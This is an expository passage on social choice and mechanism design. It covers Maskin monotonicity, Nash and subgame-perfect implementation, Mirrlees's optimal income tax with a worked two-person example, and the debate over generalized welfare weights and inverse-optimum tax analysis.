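The weak Pareto rule, which selects a state unless there is another that everyone strictly prefers to it, is monotonic. If the rule selects a, then for any other state b, someone finds a at least as good as b. That person still does after any change in preferences that does not lower a relative to other states in anyone's ranking, so the rule still selects a. The rule also satisfies no veto power, so with three or more people a planner can implement it whatever preferences are possible.

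The strict version fails monotonicity if people can be indifferent. Suppose Ann prefers a to b, Ben and Cara prefer b, and the rule selects a. If Ann and Cara become indifferent between a and b, then b is better for Ben and worse for nobody, so the strict version excludes a. But monotonicity requires the rule to keep selecting a, because Ann still finds a at least as good as b. In exchange economies where people always want more of every good, the two versions of the rule coincide and this conflict does not arise.

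Borda's rule violates Maskin monotonicity in the earlier example with x, y and z. When 45 of every 100 voters move z from second place to last, x stays at the top of their rankings, yet y overtakes it. Plurality rule violates the condition in the Republican primary example, where Kasich overtakes Trump when 25% of voters move Rubio from first place to last, even though Trump does not fall in anyone's ranking. According to Maskin and Sjöström, a planner cannot even weakly implement either rule once there are three or more states.

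If payments are possible and utility is quasi-linear, the rule that builds the project with the highest sum of money valuations and charges nobody is Maskin monotonic. Suppose it selects the library, which Ann values at 4 more than the bridge. She is then indifferent between the library and the bridge with a payment of 4 to her. If her preferences change but the library does not fall below that alternative in her ranking, she must still value the library at least 4 more than the bridge. The same reasoning applies to every resident and every other project, so the library still has the highest total.

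With three or more residents, the planner can therefore build the best project without collecting any money in equilibrium, which the VCG mechanism cannot do. The payments are only outcomes that a dissenter could request. Unlike the VCG mechanism, however, this approach requires the residents to know one another's valuations.

Maximising the lowest valuation still violates Maskin monotonicity. In the earlier example, the maximin choice switches from the bridge to the library when Ann's valuations of them change from 5 and 1 to 11 and 5, although the bridge has not fallen in her ranking.

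### Why E* fails

The function E* ranks allocations by the lowest fraction of the total stock that anyone finds as good as their own bundle. It uses only people's orderings, but it still violates Maskin monotonicity.

Suppose Ann and Ben share 12 loaves and 12 bottles. Ann's utility from a loaves and b bottles is a²b, and Ben's is ab². E* is highest when Ann has 8 loaves and 4 bottles, and Ben has 4 loaves and 8 bottles. Each then has a utility of 256. Either of them would also get a utility of 256 from about 6.35 loaves and 6.35 bottles, since 6.35³ is about 256.

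Now suppose Ann's preferences change so that she wants bread and wine in a fixed proportion, and her utility is very close to the smaller of a/8 and b/4. A bundle can then be noticeably better for her than 8 loaves and 4 bottles only if it has more of both, and she already preferred any such bundle before the change. If the approximation is suitably chosen, every bundle that the stock allows and that she now prefers to 8 loaves and 4 bottles is one she preferred before. Ben's preferences stay the same. A monotonic rule must therefore keep the old allocation, but E* does not.

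| Ann's preferences | Ann's loaves and bottles | Ben's loaves and bottles | Equal amounts as good as Ann's bundle | Equal amounts as good as Ben's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| New | 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 | about 8 | 6.35 |
| New | 7.07 and 3.54 | 4.93 and 8.46 | about 7.07 | 7.07 |

Ann now needs about 8 loaves to be as well off as before, however much wine comes with them. Her bundle therefore counts as two-thirds of the stock, while Ben's still counts as 53%. Moving some of both goods from Ann to Ben raises E* until each has the equivalent of about 59% of the stock.

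Ben would gain from this change, but he cannot prove that it should be made. To expose a false consensus, someone has to ask for an allocation that they now prefer to the agreed one but did not prefer before. Neither Ann nor Ben can do this, because Ann's new tastes only make other bundles less attractive to her and Ben's tastes have not changed.

A competitive market that starts from an equal split does not have this problem. If Ann and Ben each start with 6 loaves and 6 bottles and the two goods have the same price, Ann trades two bottles for two loaves. This leads to the same allocation as before, in which she has 8 loaves and 4 bottles and Ben has 4 loaves and 8 bottles. After her tastes change, her bundle is still the best she can afford, so the market outcome does not change. The same holds in general, because a bundle that is best within a budget remains best if it does not fall in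 the person's ranking relative to any other bundle in that budget.

The market rule can fail to be monotonic when someone consumes none of some good. A change in tastes for bundles larger than the total stock can then change the market outcome, even though everyone still ranks the feasible states in the same order. Maskin and Sjöström describe a slightly broader rule that ignores such bundles and is monotonic. Leonid Hurwicz and William Thomson showed in 1979 that, under certain assumptions, every rule a planner can implement in Nash equilibrium must include all the allocations that this broader rule selects.

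### Rules with a single best state

The failure of E* is one case of a general result. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that on a rich domain, any rule that selects one state at each profile and is implementable in Nash equilibrium is also strategy-proof.

The proof uses richness in the same way as the earlier argument about groups. Suppose Ann changes her report from her true ordering R to R′, and the outcome moves from a to b. If b had not risen relative to a from R to R′, richness would guarantee an ordering R″ at which monotonicity required the outcome to be both a and b, which is impossible. So b has risen relative to a, which means Ann truly likes a at least as much as b and gains nothing from her false report.

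On a rich domain, a planner who insists on a single best state therefore gains nothing by moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium. If all orderings are possible and the rule can select at least three states, depending on the orderings, it is dictatorial by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Dasgupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Pareto-optimal rules in exchange economies with at least two goods. Their argument relies on their theorem about strategy-proof rules. That theorem is false for three or more people, because a strategy-proof rule can let Cara's tastes determine whether Ann or Ben gets the entire stock. But this rule is not monotonic. Cara gets nothing either way, and no change in her tastes can lower her ranking of an allocation that gives her nothing, so monotonicity would require the outcome to stay the same when only her tastes change.

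The same observation restores the conclusion. By Momi's theorem and its later extension, an efficient and strategy-proof rule gives one person everything at each profile. If Ann gets everything at one profile, that allocation cannot fall in her ranking when preferences change, because it is always her favourite, or in the others' rankings, because it is always among their worst. By monotonicity, she must then get everything at every profile.

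When people strictly prefer mixed bundles, E* and many other Paretian welfare functions have exactly one best allocation at each profile. By this result, no mechanism can implement that allocation in Nash equilibrium unless it always gives everything to the same person. Weak implementation is no easier, because it only lets the planner leave out some optima when there are several.

Rules that select several states avoid this problem because a and b can both be acceptable at R″. The Pareto rule and the competitive rule are both of this kind. But the equilibria of a mechanism for the Pareto rule include allocations that leave Ben with almost nothing, and the planner cannot choose which equilibrium occurs. To use such a rule, she has to replace the goal of reaching the best allocation with a set of allocations she is prepared to accept.

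### Equal treatment and envy

A planner who settles for such a set may still want it to be fair. One modest requirement, often called horizontal equity, is that people with identical preferences should end up equally well off by those preferences. Maniquet and Fleurbaey (1997), in *Implementability and Horizontal Equity Imply No-Envy*, showed that a monotonic rule meeting this requirement never selects an allocation in which anyone prefers another person's bundle to their own, which is a much stronger property. This statement of their result follows Hayashi (2023), in *Egalitarian equivalence and implementability imply equal division*.

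To see why, suppose the rule selects an allocation in which Ann envies Ben. On the usual domain of preferences for goods, there is an ordering that ranks Ben's bundle above Ann's and that both could adopt without their own bundle falling relative to any other. By monotonicity, the rule must keep the allocation after both adopt this ordering. Ann and Ben then have the same preferences, but Ben has the bundle they both prefer, which violates equal treatment.

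The competitive rule with equal starting shares passes this stronger test, because each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle. Egalitarian equivalence instead requires one bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own. Hayashi proves that if there are more people than goods, a monotonic rule that always meets this requirement must select equal division. Equal division is usually inefficient, since people with different tastes could all gain by trading.

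The theorem does not cover Ann and Ben's economy, which has two people and two goods. With two people, every envy-free allocation is also egalitarian-equivalent, and the rule that selects all envy-free allocations is monotonic. A planner can therefore guarantee egalitarian equivalence without equal division, but cannot guarantee the allocation that E* ranks first. Hayashi leaves open what happens with three or more people and at least as many goods as people.

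### Sharing the cost of a network

Economies with payments show the same split between efficiency and distribution. *Implementation of welfare maximizing networks* (Hougaard and Tvede, 2025) studies three or more people who can benefit from links between places, such as roads or cables. They know the costs and one another's valuations, but the planner does not. The planner wants the network with the highest total value minus cost, without charging anyone more than the network is worth to them.

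Hougaard and Tvede prove that a planner can fully implement the rule that selects all such outcomes. But the planner can't implement any rule of this kind that fixes one division of the cost, even if the planner knows the costs. This excludes the Shapley value, which divides the gains according to what each person adds on average as people join the group in different orders.

Suppose a road costs 12, and consider three sets of valuations.

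| Ann | Ben | Cara | What acceptable payments require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | Ann pays at least 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | Ann pays at most 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | Both of the payment plans selected above must remain |

Nobody values the road less in the third row than in either of the first two, so neither payment plan falls in anyone's ranking. By monotonicity, the rule must select both plans in the third row. The planner can ensure that the town builds the road, but she cannot also settle how Ann and Ben share the cost.

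Hougaard and Tvede also study a much simpler mechanism. Everyone proposes a network and a division of its cost. If all the proposals match, the planner carries them out, and otherwise she builds nothing. The mechanism works if groups can coordinate their messages, because the whole group would abandon any agreement if another were better for everyone. Without coordination, building nothing is also an equilibrium, since no one can change the outcome alone.

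### Mechanisms that rule out more equilibria

A planner can implement more rules if she assumes more about behaviour. In 1991, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava assumed that nobody sends a dominated message, meaning one that is never better than some other message and sometimes worse. This assumption rules out the equilibrium in which all three residents write "library" although they prefer the bridge. With three or more people and no veto power, the planner can then implement almost every ordinal rule.

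In exchange economies, a fairly simple mechanism can implement E* under this assumption. In a two-person version by Matthew Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, Ann and Ben each report both people's preferences. Ann gets nothing if her report of Ben's preferences differs from what he reports, and the same rule applies to Ben. To give them a reason to be honest about their own preferences, the mechanism lets each name two allocations instead of reporting preferences. If Ben does this, he gets nothing, and Ann gets whichever of the two ranks higher under her reported preferences.

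Lying about her preferences could therefore leave Ann worse off, but only if Ben chose a message that gives him nothing. Maskin and Sjöström call this the mechanism's "most disturbing feature". If Ann is sure that Ben would never do that, she has no strict reason to avoid a lie that he will match.

In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a different method, in which people act in stages. They assumed subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires everyone to act in their own interest at every stage, including stages they do not expect to reach. Suppose Ann has a painting that is of no use to her. Ben values it at 10 or 20, and he and Ann both know which. The planner does not know, but wants Ben to buy it for half its value to him.

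This rule is not monotonic. If Ben's value rises from 10 to 20, buying the painting for 5 has not fallen in his ranking or Ann's, but the rule now requires a price of 10. A two-stage mechanism based on the one in Maskin and Sjöström solves the problem:

1. Ann and Ben each report Ben's value. If the reports match, he buys the painting for half that amount.
2. If they differ, Ben pays a fine of 30 and then decides whether to buy the painting for another 15. This is worth doing if his value is 20 but not if it is 10, so his decision shows which report was true. If it supports Ann's report, she receives 20. If it supports Ben's, she pays 30.

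Suppose the painting is worth 20 to Ben but both report 10. Ann would get a price of 5, but if she reports 20 instead, she triggers the second stage, in which Ben buys the painting and she receives 20. If both falsely report 20, Ann also gains by deviating, because she could report 10 and get 20 instead of a price of 10. Different reports are not an equilibrium either, since Ben can avoid the fine by matching Ann's report. In the only equilibrium, both report the true value and neither pays a fine.

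Maskin and Sjöström show that the method works for any rule with one outcome per situation if payments and valuations are bounded and any two situations differ in someone's preferences over projects and payments. The planner could then distinguish Ann's valuations of 5 and 1 from valuations of 11 and 5, the case in which maximin could not be implemented before. The planner still could not distinguish 5 and 1 from 6 and 2, because Ann's preferences are the same for both. The method also extends to costs. According to Hougaard and Tvede, Suresh Mutuswami and Eyal Winter used a sequential mechanism to implement the Shapley value for networks when the planner knows the cost of each link.

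### Doubt and retaliation

Sequential mechanisms are fragile because they depend heavily on what people would do at stages they should never reach. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 2012 that if such a mechanism implements a rule that is not monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts about the true situation can create a bad equilibrium. In the painting example, a report from Ann that Ben did not expect may change his estimate of the painting's value. His decision in the second stage then no longer shows what he believed at the start.

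Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism on buyers and sellers in the laboratory. In one setting both knew the good's value exactly, and in the other they were slightly uncertain about it. Even with perfect information, participants lied in a substantial number of cases, and many of the liars held pessimistic beliefs. An earlier version of the study, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2015), suggests that doubts about one another's rationality, together with small uncertainties about value, may explain why nobody uses these mechanisms in practice.

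Such pessimism can be reasonable. If Ann honestly reports 20 after Ben has reported 10, she gets her reward only if he then buys the painting. If he refuses by mistake, she pays 30 even though she told the truth.

Ben may also refuse on purpose. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines lead people to retaliate against those who legitimately challenge a lie. With the numbers above, refusing costs Ben only 5, but it turns Ann's reward of 20 into a fine of 30. If she expects this, she is better off going along with his lie and accepting a price of 5. The paper adds such motives to the theory and uses it to design a more robust mechanism with high rates of honesty and efficiency.

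*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presents two-stage mechanisms that begin with simultaneous reports. When people have complete information, these mechanisms can implement any rule that assigns one outcome to each situation. They still work with small amounts of uncertainty and several kinds of imperfect reasoning. In the paper's experiments, the mechanism produced more honesty and greater efficiency than a variety of earlier proposals did, and participants were willing to use it when given the choice.

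These results weaken the case against sequential mechanisms in general but support the case against large fines. A planner cannot justify a large fine by arguing that nobody will pay it in equilibrium, because the size of the fine affects whether people reach that equilibrium.

### Accepting a small chance of error

A planner can also get around monotonicity by accepting a small probability of the wrong outcome. Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, let the planner choose lotteries over a finite list of states. If there are at least three people and none of them is ever indifferent among all the states, she can then implement any ordinal rule as closely as she likes. Serrano describes monotonicity as an extremely weak condition in this setting.

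To approximate Borda's rule, the planner can choose x with probability 98%, and y and z with probability 1% each, instead of choosing x for certain. When the 45 voters move z from second place to last, x stays at the top of their rankings, but this lottery falls below one that chooses x with probability 98% and y with probability 2%, because they now prefer y to z. A monotonic rule may therefore change its choice, and the planner can follow Borda's rule with a 2% chance of error.

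The same reasoning works for any change in preferences. If people maximise expected utility, their indifference surfaces over lotteries are flat. When someone's preferences change, the surface through the chosen lottery tilts, so some nearby lottery that was worse than the chosen one must become better. This requires the chosen lottery to give every state some probability, so the planner has to accept a chance of error.

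Abreu and Matsushima showed how to do without integer games. In their mechanism, each person reports their own preferences once and then reports the whole preference profile many times. A small part of the outcome depends on the report of one's own preferences, in a way that makes honesty best. With 1,000 profile reports, each affects only a thousandth of the rest of the outcome, and the first person to contradict what people said about themselves pays a small fine. Lying in the first profile report costs more than it can gain, so nobody does it. Once everyone knows that, the same argument applies to the second profile report, and so on to the last.

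A 1994 version of the method with small fines can implement a rule exactly, but Ann may need to trust a very long chain of reasoning about what Ben expects her to expect. With approximate implementation, the planner must sometimes carry out a state that everyone knows is wrong. If the residents expect the planner to draw again whenever that happens, the lottery no longer gives them the right incentives.

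Lotteries also let a planner use some information about strength of preference. Suppose Ann likes the bridge best and the library least, and is indifferent between the park for certain and a 90% chance of the bridge with a 10% chance of the library. If her utility is 0 for the library and 1 for the bridge, it is 0.9 for the park. A planner could scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 in this way and add them up for each project. The totals depend only on people's preferences over lotteries, so the planner can approximately implement a rule based on them.

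Choices among lotteries still do not show whether Ann cares more than Cara. Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 1 counts someone who hardly minds which project the town builds as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it. This is a value judgement, and the planner has to defend it on other grounds. With only a bridge and a library to choose from, every resident who is not indifferent gives one project 1 and the other 0, so adding up the scores is the same as taking a majority vote.

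## Welfare orderings as objectives under incentive constraints

For many welfare orderings, no mechanism can reach the best state. The planner can still keep her ordering, work out which states she can reach when people act on their private information, and pick the one that ranks highest. Myerson and Satterthwaite did this for trade by looking for the mechanism with the largest average gain. Economists call the result second-best, because incentives, as well as resources and technology, restrict the choice. The main application is income taxation.

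### A two-person tax problem

Suppose Ann produces one unit of a consumption good per hour (w = 1) and Ben produces two (w = 2). Someone who produces y therefore works y/w hours. With consumption c, their utility is

c − (y/w)²/2.

The planner uses maximin, which ranks states by the lowest utility, and total consumption cannot exceed total output. If she knows who is who, the solution takes three steps:

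1. One more unit of output costs its producer y/w² in effort. Production is efficient when this cost equals 1, so Ann produces 1 and Ben produces 4.
2. Total output is 5 and the effort costs are 0.5 and 2, which leaves a total utility of 2.5.
3. The planner can move consumption from one to the other without loss, so she gives each a utility of 1.25. Ann consumes 1.75 and Ben 3.25.

Now suppose the planner sees only output. Ben can produce 1 and collect Ann's 1.75. This takes him half an hour and lowers his utility by 0.125, so he ends up with 1.625 instead of 1.25.

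To stop Ben from imitating Ann, the planner has to make his own plan at least as good for him as hers. Let Ann produce y and have utility uA.

1. Ann consumes uA + y²/2. With the same output and consumption, Ben would get uA + y²/2 − y²/8 = uA + 3y²/8. The planner gives him exactly this much, since anything more would come at Ann's expense.
2. Ben still produces 4. Ann has no wish to imitate him, so changing his output would only waste utility. Total utility is then 2 + y − y²/2.
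3. Since uB = uA + 3y²/8, it follows that 2uA = 2 + y − 7y²/8.
4. This is highest at y = 4/7, where uA = 8/7, or about 1.143, and uB = 62/49, or about 1.265.

| Plan | Ann's output | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Ben has no reason to imitate, Ann's output unchanged | 1 | 1.063 | 1.438 | 2.5 |
| Ben has no reason to imitate, Ann's output chosen by maximin | 4/7 | 1.143 | 1.265 | 2.408 |

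Compared with the second plan, the last plan raises Ann's utility by 0.08 and lowers Ben's by 0.17, so total utility falls by about 0.09. Cutting Ann's output saves her more effort than it would save Ben if he imitated her. The planner can therefore reduce her consumption by as much as the saved effort is worth to her, which leaves her equally well off but makes her plan less attractive to Ben. The planner can then take more from Ben without giving him a reason to imitate her.

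Implemented as a tax system, the plan gives Ann a subsidy of about 0.73 and collects the same amount from Ben. Ann's marginal tax rate is 3/7, or about 43%, because 4/7 of a unit of consumption would compensate her for the effort of producing one more unit of output, yet she doesn't produce it. Ben's marginal rate is zero.

Ann and Ben have to stand for two equal groups in a large population. If they were the only two people and the planner knew that one had w = 2, Ben's lie would mean that both claimed w = 1, and she would know that one of them had lied. She could threaten to leave both with nothing in that case, and honesty would then be a Nash equilibrium even under the full-information plan.

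### Why the planner needs the whole ordering

With full information, a planner who maximises ln uA + ln uB would also choose utilities of 1.25 each. But if Ben can imitate Ann, this planner would set Ann's output at about 0.91, which gives Ann a utility of 1.09 and Ben 1.40. A social choice rule that lists only the best states under full information is therefore the same for this planner and the maximin planner, even though they would set different taxes when Ben can imitate Ann.

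Both of their plans are inefficient, since a planner who knew everyone's productivity could make both groups better off. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two plans, because Ann prefers one and Ben the other. The planner therefore needs an ordering that ranks inefficient states against each other and against efficient ones. A planner who maximised the unweighted sum of utilities would never cut Ann's output, since the cut redistributes utility but lowers the total.

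Which states the planner can reach also depends on what she can observe. If she could see hours as well as output, she could calculate w and return to 1.25 each. An ordering of all states ranks the reachable ones whatever she can observe.

### Mirrlees's income tax

Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, posed this problem for a whole population. Everyone has the same utility function u(x, y), where x is consumption and y is time worked, but people differ in their skill n, the labour they provide per unit of time. The government observes the total labour each person provides, z = ny, but not n or y. It chooses a schedule c(z), the consumption it allows someone who provides z, and people then choose how much to work. The government maximises the sum of G(u) over the population, where G can give priority to people with low utility, subject to what the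 economy can produce.

The government could reach the full-information optimum if it did not have to let people choose their own labour supply. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* identifies this constraint as the reason the problem is second-best.

Mirrlees replaced the requirement with a condition on how utility rises with skill. Someone slightly more skilled can provide the same labour in less time, so the schedule has to leave them better off. If uy is the rate at which utility changes with time worked, which is negative, then

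du/dn = −y × uy / n.

The gap of 3y²/8 between Ann and Ben comes from the same reasoning. Under a mild assumption about preferences, a schedule can produce a pattern of work only if more skilled people provide at least as much labour as less skilled people.

Mirrlees calculated examples in which utility depends on the logarithms of consumption and leisure, with a spread of skills based on earnings data. In one example, a full day's work produces 0.40 on average and the government maximises the unweighted sum of utilities. With full information, everyone would consume 0.19, and among those who worked, the more skilled would work longer and have lower utility. No income tax can achieve this outcome, because the more skilled can always imitate the less skilled. Under the best income tax, almost everyone would work, and someone who did not would consume only 0.03.

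The results surprised Mirrlees, who had expected them to support high tax rates. Rates were fairly low, the schedules were close to straight lines, and the highest marginal rates fell on rather low incomes. A more egalitarian G raised the rates. A much wider spread of skills raised them further, and 27% of people then did no work. Mirrlees concluded that income tax is a much weaker tool against inequality than people had thought, and suggested adding taxes based on hours worked or other evidence of skill. The numbers depend heavily on the assumed preferences and distribution of skills, which Mirrlees considered hard to estimate.

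### Large economies

In a two-person society, a more elaborate mechanism than a tax schedule can do better, because the planner can compare reports. Dasgupta and colleagues cite Peter Hammond's 1979 work on economies so large that no one person's lie significantly affects the outcome. Comparing reports doesn't help in such economies. A strategy-proof mechanism still gives Ben his favourite among the bundles he could get by changing his report. But his report no longer affects the totals, so if the mechanism treats people alike when the planner cannot tell them apart, those people all choose from the same bundles.

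Any such mechanism therefore amounts to letting people choose from a common budget set, as an income tax does, so no anonymous strategy-proof mechanism can do better for the planner than the best tax schedule. A large population also removes the usual reason to lie in a competitive market, because one person's report no longer moves the price, but it does not let the planner base lump-sum transfers on hidden productivity.

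Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, lets small groups lie to the planner and trade in secret. No group can gain by doing so if everyone faces the same linear prices for the goods they can exchange, and if people the planner cannot tell apart have identical budget sets. Under assumptions similar to those of the second welfare theorem, these conditions are also necessary. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, also by Hammond, gives conditions under which the only mechanisms that prevent such gains are those with linear prices and lump-sum transfers that do not depend on individual characteristics.

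This restriction can be severe. Suppose people in the tax example can secretly pass output to one another before reporting it. A productive person could accept Ann's plan, report 4/7, and sell further output to other productive people, who would report it as their own. The buyers would pay almost 1 per unit, because that is the disutility of producing their last unit themselves. The seller's utility would be about 2.7 instead of 1.265.

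To prevent such trades, the planner has to tax every unit at the same rate t and give everyone the same grant. Ann then produces 1 − t, Ben produces 4(1 − t), and the grant is 2.5t(1 − t). Ann's utility is

(1 − t)²/2 + 2.5t(1 − t),

which is highest at t = 37.5%. Ann gets 0.78 and Ben 1.37, so hidden trade costs Ann about 0.36.

### Fair orderings for taxation

Ann and Ben have the same preferences over consumption and hours, so whoever is on the higher indifference curve is better off. Comparisons are harder when people differ in how much they dislike work, because low consumption may then reflect low pay or a preference for leisure.

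Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have developed social orderings for this problem that use only people's preference orderings. As with E*, the observer measures each person's situation by a hypothetical one that the person finds equally good. In one version, the observer fixes a reference wage and finds the cash grant that, together with the freedom to work at that wage, would leave each person as well off as they are now. The observer then ranks states by the smallest of these grants.

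Suppose Ann's preferences are still represented by c − h²/2, where h is hours worked, but Cara dislikes work more and her preferences are represented by c − h².

| | Consumption | Hours | Equivalent grant, reference wage 1 | Equivalent grant, reference wage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Cara | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Ann is worse off if the reference wage is 1, but Cara is worse off if it is 0. As with the yardstick for E*, the observer needs an ethical reason for choosing the wage. If both can actually earn 1 per hour, a reference wage of 1 treats them as equally well off when the government leaves them alone, so a difference in taste alone is no reason to redistribute. A reference wage of 0 partly compensates Cara for disliking work.

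Ann and Ben have the same preferences, so any fixed reference wage ranks them as their utilities did in the tax problem. The planner therefore doesn't need to know how much satisfaction either of them gets to use the maximin plan. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard such criteria as well-behaved Bergson–Samuelson functions. Their main drawback is that fairness conditions based only on orderings usually give absolute priority to the worst-off person, as leximin does.

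### Welfare weights without a welfare function

Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed a way to bring fairness into tax policy without first constructing an ordering. Each person i has a positive weight gi, the social value of giving them one more dollar. If a small reform changes their tax by ΔTi and leaves revenue unchanged, it is desirable when

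the sum of gi × ΔTi is negative.

In utilitarian tax theory, the welfare weight gi on person i is that person's marginal utility of consumption. Saez and Stantcheva choose the weights directly. A libertarian might give more weight to people who have paid more tax, and someone concerned with poverty might give weight only to people below a poverty line.

The standard formula for the optimal marginal tax rate at income z still applies:

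T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

Here G is the average weight of people with incomes of at least z, relative to the population average. The elasticity e measures how strongly earnings respond to the share of an extra dollar that people keep, and α is z times the density of incomes at z, divided by the share of people above z. If G is 0.4, α is 1.5 and e is 0.4, the rate is 50%. If G falls to 0.1 and the other values stay the same, the rate rises to 60%.

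The method seems to combine broad ethical values with the Pareto principle, since any policy that is locally optimal by these weights is also locally Pareto efficient. This is surprising given Kaplow and Shavell's (2004) result in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. Suppose a welfare function ranks x above y because x is fairer, although everyone is indifferent between them. If the function is continuous, it still ranks x higher after everyone in y receives a small enough extra amount of some good, even though everyone now prefers y.

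Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that the weights avoid this conflict only because no consistent ranking underlies them. In Sher's example, there are three regions of equal size, and everyone can earn z at an effort cost of z²/2. The weights are libertarian, so they rise with the tax a person pays. A lump-sum tax of 1/2 and a marginal rate of 100% both leave a person with zero utility, but under the 100% rate they earn nothing and pay nothing.

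| | East pays | Interior pays | West pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1/2, as a lump sum | 0, with a marginal rate of 100% | 1/4, as a lump sum |
| Policy B | 0, with a marginal rate of 100% | 1/2, as a lump sum | 1/4, as a lump sum |

1. The government can move gradually from A to B while keeping revenue and everyone's utility constant. Nobody gains or loses at any step, so A and B tie.
2. Now consider raising East's tax slightly and lowering West's by the same amount. Under A, East already pays more than West and has a larger weight, so the change is bad. Under B, East pays less than West, so the change is good.
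3. By the first argument, the changed version of A ties with the changed version of B.
4. So A is better than changed A, which ties with changed B, which is better than B, which ties with A.

Sher proves a general version for utility of the form used here, with taxes that depend only on income. A transitive ranking can agree with the weights if and only if each type of person's weight depends only on their utility. Otherwise the weights rank some policies in a cycle, even policies that differ very little. Libertarian weights are consistent if incomes are fixed, because a person's tax then determines their utility.

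One defence is that a government needs weights only at its present tax policy. Sher replies that a government whose present policy is not optimal has to examine others, and that an account of what the weights depend on already implies comparisons among many policies. The defence is still somewhat persuasive for an official judging a single small reform, but it fails for a series of reforms. Starting from B, the government could move to changed B, then to changed A, then to A, and back to B, and every step would be an improvement or neutral under the weights.

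Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply to Saez and Stantcheva by returning to a social welfare function and using fairness to choose how it measures each person's situation. Sher would give up some Pareto efficiency instead. If taxing someone violates their rights, for instance, a small loss of welfare for everyone might be acceptable if it meant fewer violations. A fair ordering rules this out, because it ranks one state above another whenever everyone prefers the first. Sher also allows that policy might follow principles that do not maximise anything.

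### Inferring weights from actual taxes

Lange proposed using the theory in reverse to check a government's professed values. Economists do this with Mirrlees's problem by looking for the welfare weights that would make the existing tax system optimal. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces this use of the problem to a 1977 paper by Christiansen.

Suppose the government gives one more euro to each household in some income group. If other households work less to qualify, the government may lose another 50 cents in revenue for each euro transferred, so each euro costs €1.50. At an optimum, the value of the transfer equals its cost, so the group's welfare weight must be 1.5.

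The same method works in the two-group tax example. An observer who saw Ann's group producing 0.91 each would infer that the government values a unit of consumption for Ann about 1.29 times as much as one for Ben. The planner who maximised the sum of logarithms has these weights at that plan, but so does a planner who always multiplies Ann's utility by 1.29 and adds Ben's. The inferred weights therefore describe how the government trades off small changes at the present policy, and many orderings could produce the same weights there.

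Isaak and Jessen (2026), in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, estimate that the German tax and benefit system is optimal if a euro for households in the poorest tenth is worth about three times as much as a euro for households at the median. Their earlier paper, *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System* (2024), gives the details, using survey data on 16,698 households and the 2019 tax and benefit rules. For each of four household types and ten income groups, they simulate an extra €100 a year and estimate how households at every income level would change their working hours.

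For single people without children, the weight is 3 in the poorest tenth and 0.8 in the fourth. At a net income of €20,000, adjusted for household size, it is 1.1 for couples with children and 0.7 for lone parents. The higher weight for couples need not mean that Germans care more about them, because extra money at this level leads some better-off couples to work less, often because the second earner stops working, and this makes the transfer more expensive. The estimated cost is informative even if the system is not optimal, though it would not then equal a social value.

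*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren 2020) estimates the weights for the United States from all 2012 income tax returns and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. The weights fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to 0.65 at the top, a ratio of about 1.77. The German and American ratios are hard to compare because they refer to different parts of the distribution and rest on different models of how people respond.

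These numbers are doubtful evidence of a society's values. Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to American policy from 1979 to 2010 and found it less straightforward to use than they had hoped. The result may also depend on political power, which *The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2025) includes in its model. In that model, people's experiences shape their views about whose welfare the government should value, and the social welfare function combines those views according to each group's political weight. Le Grand and his coauthors estimate the function from public debt and taxes on capital, labour and consumption. A function estimated this way can explain a government's choices without justifying them.

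Hendren also uses the weights to measure how much it costs to move money between income groups through the tax system, without attributing any values to the government. Hicks and Kaldor's compensation test requires this measure when lump-sum transfers are unavailable. Suppose a project gives high earners $1.50 for every dollar it takes from low earners. It passes the original test because the winners gain more than the losers lose. But the high earners' gain is worth only 1.50 × 0.65 = 0.98 in these weights, against a loss of 1.15, so the government could not tax the winners enough to compensate the losers. If the high earners gained $2 instead, their gain would be worth 1.30 and the project would pass.
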